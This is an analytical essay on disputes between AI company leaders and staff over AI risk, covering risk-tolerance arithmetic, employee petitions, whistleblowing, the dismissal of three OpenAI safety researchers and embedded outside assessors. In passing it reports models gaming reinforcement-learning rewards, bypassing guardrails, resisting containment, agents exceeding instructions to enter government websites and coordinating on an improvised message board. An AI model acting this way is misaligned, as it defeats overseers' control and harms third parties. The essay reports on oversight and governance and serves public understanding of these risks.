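According to The Next Web, sceptics again accused leading companies of backing safety rules to keep out smaller rivals. That tactic is a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, asked why worried chief executives didn't just stop. The signatories answer that a company that stops alone will fall behind, and an ordinary engineer can't stop a company anyway.

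Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer at Google who signed the petition, replied to the sceptics in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). He wrote that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere, and that people may suspect hidden motives because it is disturbing to think the signatories mean what they say. He can vouch only for the people he knows, and he is hardly neutral. But regulatory capture is a poor explanation for signatories such as Carroll, since an indefinite ban on AI development would destroy the business of Carroll's employer.

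Commercial self-interest could still explain some executives' support. A pacing system that kept newcomers from training large models would protect today's leading companies, while one that held back the most advanced models as others caught up would hurt them. The statement doesn't specify which kind the signatories want, so an executive seeking a commercial advantage and a researcher afraid of the risks could both sign it. Altman said that pacing must not feel like regulatory capture or collusion among the companies.

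### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026, by contrast, Google and OpenAI employees made a demand of their own leaders. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided", the employees urged their leaders to hold to the same limits. They argued that the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that a rival would give in, which "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*).

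The letter began with nearly 50 signatures from OpenAI and 175 from Google (The Decoder, *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic style red lines*). By February 28 it had 93 from OpenAI and 573 from Google (*Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns*, 2026). By March 10 the total was close to 900 (Nolan, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, 2026).

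At OpenAI, almost four times as many people signed the July statement, which the company endorsed, as had signed the February letter by the end of February. At Google, almost three times as many signed the February letter as the July statement. OpenAI's employees may have been reluctant to oppose management in public. Only eleven people from OpenAI signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, in which current and former employees complained that they could not voice concerns freely, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*.

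Other explanations are possible. Google's workers have a history of protest against military contracts, and many more of them work outside AI research and may care more about weapons than about recursive self-improvement. The February count also covers the letter's first few days, while the organisers had prepared the July statement in advance.

The February letter did not stop either company. Hours after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed, OpenAI made its own deal, apparently on terms that Anthropic had rejected. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned and said that the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons "deserved more deliberation than they got". Altman later apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Employees can claim some credit for his change of position, but customers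 were also boycotting ChatGPT.

Google's leaders conceded less to their staff. In late April more than 580 employees urged Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work, and The Next Web reported that the company confirmed a deal the next day. Google had signed it at 4 p.m. on Monday, April 27, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), so the protest had little time to change anything. Under the contract, Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, but experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect those limits. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and called the result "shameful".

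The two sides did not divide neatly by rank here either. In March, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, joined more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Seven weeks later, Google accepted the kind of terms Anthropic had refused. The dispute was about surveillance and weapons, so it is weak evidence of how either group rates the risk of extinction. But it does show that leaders can decide against what they know many employees want, even when a senior colleague sympathises with those employees.

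In 2018, by contrast, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company let its contract lapse. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had since weakened workers' bargaining power, and that Google had made organising harder by shutting down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. About a thousand people had signed the new letter by May 2026, according to an anonymous DeepMind researcher. The researcher hoped employees could use "the little leverage that exists" to get more openness about such contracts.

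## How much risk each group is willing to accept

Executives and employees who agree on every technical fact can still disagree if the executives are willing to accept more risk. Employees who lose an argument with management sometimes conclude that their leaders don't see the danger, when the leaders may see it just as clearly.

### A simple rule for going ahead

Suppose that building a powerful AI system either succeeds, which brings a benefit B, or causes a catastrophe, which costs L. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the probability of success is 1 − p, and the expected value of going ahead is (1 − p)B − pL. Going ahead beats never building the system when this value is above zero, which is the case when

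p < B / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the person's risk tolerance. It depends only on how bad the catastrophe would be compared with how good success would be.

If the benefit of success, B, is 1, an executive who thinks a catastrophe would be five times as bad as success would be good sets the loss, L, at 5 and accepts a risk of up to one in six, or about 17 percent. An engineer who sets L at 20 accepts up to one in 21, or about 5 percent. If both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, the executive continues because the expected value is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, while the engineer stops because it is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1.

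The rule also shows how bad someone thinks a catastrophe would be, given the risk they would accept. Someone who would go ahead at 10 percent but no higher must think a catastrophe is nine times as bad as success is good. Someone who would go ahead at 25 percent, the top of Dario Amodei's public range for the collapse of civilisation, must think a catastrophe is at most three times as bad. But Amodei has not said that he accepts such a trade, because he compares Anthropic's work with a world in which rivals build powerful AI without Anthropic.

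### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares going ahead with never building the system, but companies can also wait. Suppose a delay would cut the executive's risk estimate from 10 to 6 percent and reduce the benefit by 5 percent. The expected value would rise from 0.4 to about 0.59. The executive should prefer to wait, even though a 10 percent risk is well within the executive's limit.

Companies also make this decision again for each model. If each of ten models carries an independent 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the engineer with the 5 percent limit might approve all ten. The combined risk would be 9.6 percent, about twice that limit.

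Both p and L can be very hard to estimate. Shane Legg's 2011 estimate of "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" includes values above and below the executive's limit. Some people think no benefit could make up for human extinction, because extinction would also prevent all future lives. For them, L has no upper bound and the acceptable risk is practically zero.

The rule also ignores the risk to anyone other than the person deciding. In the foreword to Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), *AI and the Future of National Security*, Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner recall that in 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton had to estimate how likely an atomic bomb was to set the atmosphere on fire and kill every living thing, and then choose whether to continue developing it. Everyone alive shared that risk, but hardly anyone knew about it.

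An AI company's leaders and staff receive an unusually large share of the rewards of success, while nearly everyone who would die in a catastrophe works elsewhere. Suppose an executive sets L at 20, like the engineer, but expects so much wealth and fame that success is worth 4 instead of 1. The executive's limit is then 4/24, or about 17 percent. An executive can therefore accept more risk than an engineer because they gain more from success, even if both consider a catastrophe equally bad. Engineers also gain from their company's success, so even their lower limit may be higher than the public's.

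### The debate over unreleased models

A dispute inside OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 can look like a disagreement about how much risk to accept. *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported on November 24 that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely.

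These people said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. One cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, earning rewards for passing tests. More capable models are better at gaming those rewards and may bypass safety guardrails if cheating brings a higher score. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully" and that many existing safety schemes would then stop working.

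People at the companies and in the wider research community were debating whether to keep releasing frontier models to the public, reserve them for internal use, or stop training new ones. Some favoured a compromise in which companies would keep their most capable models internal and offer outsiders products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics.

Using a model only inside the company keeps it away from criminals, but the model could still escape during the company's own tests. OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. A company could also use an internal model to build more capable successors. Ending training would prevent that, but it would give up the benefits of better models. Which option an employee prefers therefore depends partly on whether they worry more about misuse or loss of control.

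Mills's sources also disagreed about whether researchers could solve the problem. Some insiders thought they could, while others were unconvinced and wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. This dispute is among technical people about the prospects of their own research, so it doesn't depend on a divide between executives and employees.

Researchers and employees also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Several said executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks, which is a separate complaint. An executive who puts profit first may estimate the danger correctly and go ahead anyway.

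### What the anonymous accounts can establish

With two dozen sources, the article is very unlikely to rest on one disgruntled employee. The sources can establish that a debate is going on and what the options are, but not how many employees take each side. Even 30 sources, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, would be only about one in 500 of the people LinkedIn listed at the two companies in July. An employee who thinks the models are safe also has less reason to contact a reporter.

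Readers also don't know the sources' jobs. A safety researcher who tested the models and a salesperson who only heard about the tests would both count as familiar with the debate. Mills said "multiple" employees called executives out of touch, but that could mean three people or fifteen.

Pachocki's signed essay supports the claim that models are getting harder to monitor, but no similar evidence supports the claim about profit. That claim is a prediction about what executives will do, and the sources may know the models well without knowing how their chief executive would weigh a large loss of revenue. The best way to test it is to look at what the companies have given up for safety.

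### The companies' replies

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow model releases. The spokesperson may have meant the measures in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which came out six days earlier. It describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools.

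Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." According to the spokesperson, the company's responsibility starts in training and covers how it uses its own models as well as what it releases. The spokesperson also said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that Anthropic might delay or withhold a model even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson gave the example of a recent model whose pretraining Anthropic had delayed to allow for more security.

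That was probably the delay Amodei described on November 30. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Anthropic therefore delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

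He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

In their replies, neither company disputed that the models were dangerous. Both answered the charge about profit with examples of restraint, but neither said how large a risk would make it stop.

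### OpenAI's partial pause

OpenAI had already slowed down in the summer because of the Hugging Face break-in and concerns about Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in it. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) reports that, immediately after the incident, the company paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while researchers used smaller runs to gather evidence that the model was aligned. Many other jobs involving Astra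 were waiting for more secure computer systems.

OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI thus accepts some needless interruptions to miss fewer real breaches, which shows a low tolerance for this kind of risk.

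The pause was also short and incomplete. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after announcing that it would slow the model's development. By then it had begun training a significantly more powerful model. The safeguards may have improved quickly enough to justify both decisions, but outsiders can't tell whether the risk fell below a fixed limit or the company relaxed the limit.

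OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a model with dangerous capabilities before releasing it, but this central rule sets no numerical limit. For capabilities OpenAI classes as critical, the rule also applies during development. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions. So executives largely decide how much risk is acceptable, and employees who would accept less can argue for a lower limit but can't impose one.

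Employees' concerns did prevail in September, when OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security problems its researchers had raised, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the model's unauthorised behaviour. A week earlier, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission.

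These decisions are evidence against the idea that executives always put profit first. They are weaker evidence of what executives would do if safety required a two-year delay, because a company could lose its place among the leaders in that time. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if only one developer paused.

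### Estimates, tolerance or trust in safeguards

Two people can agree on how risky a model would be without safeguards and on how much risk is acceptable, and still disagree about releasing it. Suppose an executive and an engineer both think that a model would carry a 20 percent risk of catastrophe without safeguards, and both would accept 5 percent. The executive believes the safeguards remove nine tenths of the risk, which leaves 2 percent. The engineer believes they remove half, which leaves 10 percent. The executive wants to release the model, but the engineer objects and will see the executive as reckless.

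Most of the November dispute fits this pattern. Employees doubted that anyone could control the models, and disagreed about whether anyone ever would. Their fear about profit is also partly about whether they can trust executives to keep safeguards that become too expensive. Mills did not report either side's probability estimates or limits on acceptable risk, so the article cannot show that executives would accept more risk than their staff.

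Risk tolerance may still explain part of the dispute. Some people who want to end AI training may think the safety problem can be solved but find even a small chance of failure unacceptable. Others may think it can't be solved. A convincing new safety method would probably change only the second group's minds.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI but also to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, under this proposal, developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew.

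An employee could accept that principle and still oppose the company at every step, because the two may disagree about when confidence is high enough. Even Altman and Brockman differ on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

### How a survey can measure tolerance

*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Tkeshelashvili et al., 2026), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, shows how to separate how likely a person thinks an AI catastrophe is from how much risk they would accept. The institute surveyed 111 US national security practitioners and experts between April 30 and July 15, 2026. About 87 percent had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, defined as at least 10 million deaths, by 2050, and how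 high that probability could be before pursuing American leadership in AI became unacceptable.

The table shows the limits that respondents set.

| Highest acceptable probability of catastrophe | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 35% |
| From 1% to below 5% | About 15% |
| From 5% to below 20% | 14% |
| 20% or higher | 12% |
| Too uncertain to say | 24% |

People with similar careers set limits on the risk they would accept that differed by a factor of more than 20. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe also varied widely. About a quarter put it at 10 percent or more, while most gave a lower figure.

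Fifty-six people gave concrete answers to both questions. Of these, 45 percent put the probability of catastrophe in a higher range than the highest level they considered acceptable, 16 percent put it in the same range and 39 percent put it lower. Together, the first two groups give the survey's main result, that 61 percent judged the risk to be at or above that level.

The 45 percent figure is more reliable than the 61 percent, because someone who chose the range from 1 to 5 percent for both answers might expect a 2 percent risk and accept 4 percent. The 61 percent is also a share of only about half the sample. It amounts to 34 people, or 31 percent of all participants, so the foreword overstates the result when it attributes the view to a majority of respondents.

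Another limit of the sample is that the organisers recruited people through professional networks, which may have attracted those already interested in AI risk. The work also had support from the Future of Life Institute, which hosts a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. On the other hand, the survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face break-in, so respondents might give higher estimates now.

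Their limits would be a poor substitute for those of AI company employees. In the survey, they weighed the risk against the economic and strategic benefits of national leadership, whereas an AI researcher might be thinking of cures for disease. And 10 million deaths would be just over 0.1 percent of humanity, so a person who accepts a 5 percent chance of that might accept only a much smaller chance of extinction.

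No researcher is known to have asked AI company staff and executives both how large they think the risk is and how much risk they would accept. If the two groups gave similar estimates but different limits, they would disagree because they tolerate different amounts of risk. Also asking how much they expect current safeguards to reduce the risk would distinguish employees who have a low limit from those who don't trust the safeguards.

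## How staff warnings reach decision-makers, or fail to

An engineer who sees a model misbehave in a test rarely tells the chief executive or a director in person. The warning usually passes through team leads, department heads and committees, any of whom can weaken it or let it drop. Executives and staff may then disagree about a risk simply because they have different facts.

### From the engineer to the board

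Many employees who have concerns never raise them. In *Organizational Silence* (2000), the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken described how employees keep quiet because they think speaking up is useless or dangerous. They blamed managers' beliefs more than employees' timidity. Managers often fear criticism, assume that staff are out for themselves and regard disagreement as unhealthy, so they seldom ask for bad news and react poorly when they get it. Employees see what happens to a colleague who complains, tell one another about it and stay silent. Managers then get the impression that nothing is wrong.

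In 2003 Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees. Of these, 85 percent remembered a time they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as negative or as a troublemaker. The sample was small, and the interviews took place years before any frontier AI company existed.

Managers may soften an employee's concern as they pass it up. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser found in 1970 that people pass on good news more readily than bad, even when they are not to blame for it. Managers also want to look in control. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of a serious accident at 20 percent. Without telling an outright lie, each of three managers lowers the figure by a third to avoid sounding alarmist, so the figure that reaches the board is about 6 percent. If the board accepts any risk below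 10 percent, it approves a project that it would have stopped on the engineer's figure.

Information can also get lost because different departments hold different parts of it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this *structural secrecy* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of why NASA launched the Space Shuttle Challenger on a cold morning in January 1986. A rubber seal in a booster rocket failed, and all seven crew members died. Vaughan argued that the way an organisation divides its work can hide a danger without anyone meaning to. Specialists know only their own part, and a person who reads a summary can't tell what it leaves out.

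The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The senior NASA officials who gave the final approval did not know that the engineers had advised against launching.

Information similarly failed to reach decision-makers at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. One team knew about the agents' improvised message board, but the leaders handling a related security problem did not. This could have happened without anyone suppressing the finding. Those leaders could have been as worried about rogue agents as any engineer and still have underestimated this danger.

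Finally, people can know about a problem and stop seeing it as one. Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance*. The Shuttle's designers expected that hot gas would never damage the seals. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found damage, analysed it and judged it tolerable. Each safe return made the next damaged seal look more ordinary. Through a series of small decisions, NASA moved far from its original standard.

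Vaughan found that engineers as well as managers had come to accept the damage. The same could happen at an AI company. Staff who repeatedly see agents break a minor rule in tests without causing harm may stop reporting it, even if executives have never ignored their reports.

### Feynman's two numbers

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew on a single flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and management gave the very low ones, he wrote in *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), an appendix to the commission's report.

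If each flight carries the same independent risk *p*, the chance of at least one loss in 100 flights is 1 − (1 − *p*)^100.

| | Engineers: 1 in 100 | Management: 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of Shuttles lost in 100 flights | 1 | 0.001 |
| Chance of at least one loss in 100 flights | 63% | 0.1% |
| Average time between losses, with one flight a day | 100 days | 274 years |

The Shuttle made 135 flights before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost two, Challenger and Columbia. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights was 39 percent by the engineers' estimate of the risk and about one in a million by management's. These calculations assume constant risk, and NASA changed the Shuttle after each disaster, but no plausible adjustment for those changes would make management's estimate credible.

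Feynman also objected to NASA's reasoning about the seals. When the gas eroded one seal a third of the way through, NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion was a clue that something was wrong.

In his memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988), Feynman described asking three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that an engine failure would ruin a flight. Two engineers' answers worked out to about 1 in 200, and the third wrote 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, but when Feynman pressed him, he said 1 in 100,000. Feynman asked only four people, but nobody is known to have put the same question to staff and management at the same time at a frontier AI company.

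Public estimates of AI risk don't show a gap between executives and staff like the one at NASA. Amodei and Evan Hubinger, his alignment science lead, give similar estimates. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI plainly know the general idea that AI could be catastrophic. They are more likely to miss specific facts, such as whether anyone had switched on the monitors for a particular test. An executive who has warned about extinction for years can miss these facts as easily as one who never thinks about it.

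The Shuttle's flight record eventually showed whose estimate of the risk was closer to the truth. No such record can exist for human extinction, so an executive and an engineer could hold very different estimates of its likelihood without ever learning who was right.

Some warnings reach decision-makers and change what they do, as when OpenAI's researchers persuaded the company to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders are likely to hear about a success like that, or about a failure that ends in an accident. They seldom hear about a warning that never reached decision-makers if no harm followed, so the known cases can't show how often warnings fail.

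### The right to warn

Employees' contracts were part of the obstacle to staff warnings in 2024. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although this put nearly $2 million at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

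The news site Vox reported the terms in May 2024. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's equity, and he promised that OpenAI would not take back anyone's earned equity. Vox then published company documents signed by Altman that gave OpenAI broad power to reclaim equity. Soon afterwards, OpenAI released former staff from the agreements. Altman may have known about the provisions, or he may have signed a long document without noticing them. If he didn't notice them, the chief executive was unaware of a policy that kept staff from voicing concerns.

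In June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of the thirteen withheld their names, while Neel Nanda of DeepMind was among those who signed openly. The signatories wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because they mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and building a dangerous AI system was not necessarily illegal.

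The signatories asked companies to commit to four things:

- Companies would not ban criticism about risks or punish it by withholding earned equity.
- Staff could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Companies would support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

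Platformer complained that the signatories called OpenAI reckless but "aren't offering many details". The lack of detail made their warning hard to assess, but their confidentiality agreements often covered those details, and their fourth demand was for permission to reveal them as a last resort.

The campaign had the most success with its first demand. In July 2024 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had also banned criticism, and said Anthropic would not enforce those bans against people with safety concerns. In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which includes an anonymous hotline for staff. A year after the letter, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that OpenAI was still the only leading company to have published its full whistleblowing policy.

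Confidentiality agreements remained, so a former employee could now call a company reckless but still couldn't publish the test result behind that opinion. Staff also complained about limits on publishing research. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people at OpenAI who tried to publish work on the risks of highly capable AI felt a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what was considered fit to publish. Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing for highly capable AI, announced his departure that October and said OpenAI had placed growing limits on what he could say in published research. According to Fortune (2024), he also noted that people often dismiss warnings from inside the industry as hype.

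OpenAI had already fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. Two years later, OpenAI had a very similar dispute with three other safety researchers.

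### The dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on October 1, 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently. Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. She had also coined the term "pacing," which the July petition made popular.

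OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", violated its policies and broken the trust its work requires. A week later it told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of clear violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. It said publicly on October 9 that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

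The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, had replied the day before in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which addressed OpenAI's safety committees and gave an account of each case. They wrote that Korbak had been in close contact with METR because the investigation required it, and had made every effort to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation. They also wrote that Balesni had talked to outsiders with the knowledge of board members and top executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

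In Wang's case, an executive had given her access to their email for recruiting, and IT had failed to remove that access when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident, reported it to the executive within minutes and asked IT again to fix the problem. All three denied leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, and said the resulting article had harmed their work. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

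Korbak said OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), Balesni said he was told the company no longer trusted him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

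OpenAI has not publicly said which rules the three people broke or what information they shared. It may have good reasons, since the details could be confidential and publishing accusations against named people carries legal risk. But outsiders have to weigh a detailed account from people who want to clear their names against a general one from a company that wants to defend its decision.

The researchers' account does not rule out OpenAI's. The researchers agree that Korbak and Balesni talked extensively with outsiders and that Wang opened a message not meant for her. The dispute is mostly about whether these acts broke the rules in force at the time. If the rules for the investigation were still changing, Korbak may have broken one that nobody had explained to him, or may have failed to check before he shared something. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by showing the evidence to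 an independent person whom both sides trust.

The timing made the dismissals look worse. On September 12, Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". About two weeks later, Greg Brockman signed an accord at the White House in which AI companies promised, among other things, to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI fired the researchers two days after that. Koch, who supports AI whistleblowers, and his two co-authors argued that the company had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. That criticism is fair only if the three researchers shared what their jobs allowed, which is disputed.

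### Did the dismissals silence other staff?

Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals, the public way OpenAI carried them out and the rumours that followed were making their former colleagues afraid to speak. This could be true even if OpenAI was right to fire all three. If employees know that they may discuss test results with METR but not training methods, most will talk freely about test results. But if the company then fires three people and says only that they mishandled sensitive information, a colleague can't tell whether test results are now forbidden too, so the safest course is to say nothing.

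The claim comes from former OpenAI employees who had reason to be angry, though Forlini also reported continuing controversy among the company's staff. Seven weeks after the dismissals became public, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic described those debates to Axios, so some staff were still talking. But they spoke anonymously to a reporter, which employees may do because they no longer trust their company's own procedures.

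The three researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring outside auditors into the company. They feared that it would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or limit auditors' access. They asked OpenAI and its rivals not to adopt changes that would make models harder to monitor. They also asked OpenAI to reaffirm publicly that staff could raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to explain exactly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

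### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI acted on the first recommendation on November 16, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Embedded assessors work inside a company and can examine internal systems that outsiders normally cannot see. OpenAI had used outside testers before. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it listed METR, Apollo and the American and British AI safety institutes among the organisations it had worked with, and said it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model. But testing a model before release reveals little about what happens during training or how a company uses the model internally.

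METR kept its role, so the researchers' worst fear did not come true. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own monitors missed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work.

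The access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the pilot's terms are "not comparable" to employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

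These limits restrict how staff can warn Apollo and what Apollo can publish. Suppose an engineer wants to tell Apollo that somebody switched off a monitor. If OpenAI has not approved that engineer in advance, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the two have a substantive conversation, so the engineer can't raise the matter in confidence. An approved engineer can talk, but Apollo can't publish what it learns unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo independently verifies it. This prevents Apollo from publishing false rumors, but it also gives management some control over which warnings become public. Apollo may still say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions.

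Transluce can report more directly to the OpenAI Foundation's board. Its staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December, without payment from the company. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from the public report, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, without any manager softening them first. Transluce can also take a dispute directly to the committee if talks with executives fail.

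Other designs would give assessors more time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate a problem. OpenAI's first projects with Apollo and Transluce last four months and six weeks respectively. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's September principles for assessors also ask for time to fix problems before publication. A delay stops criminals from exploiting a weakness before it is fixed, but the public also hears about the danger later.

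OpenAI's response to the other recommendations is less clear. Its wider monitoring of what models do doesn't stop their reasoning from becoming harder to read. The new agreements give staff some rules for talking to assessors, which is part of what the researchers asked for, but they allow less openness than Korbak and colleagues remembered as normal in exchanges with outside experts.

### Internal routes and legal protection

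An OpenAI employee with a concern can also go to a manager, use the hotline or write to the bodies that Korbak and colleagues addressed. These include the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of senior staff who recommend safeguards to OpenAI's leaders. The three researchers wrote to these bodies only after losing their jobs. Whether current employees would do the same depends partly on how well the law would protect them if the company retaliated.

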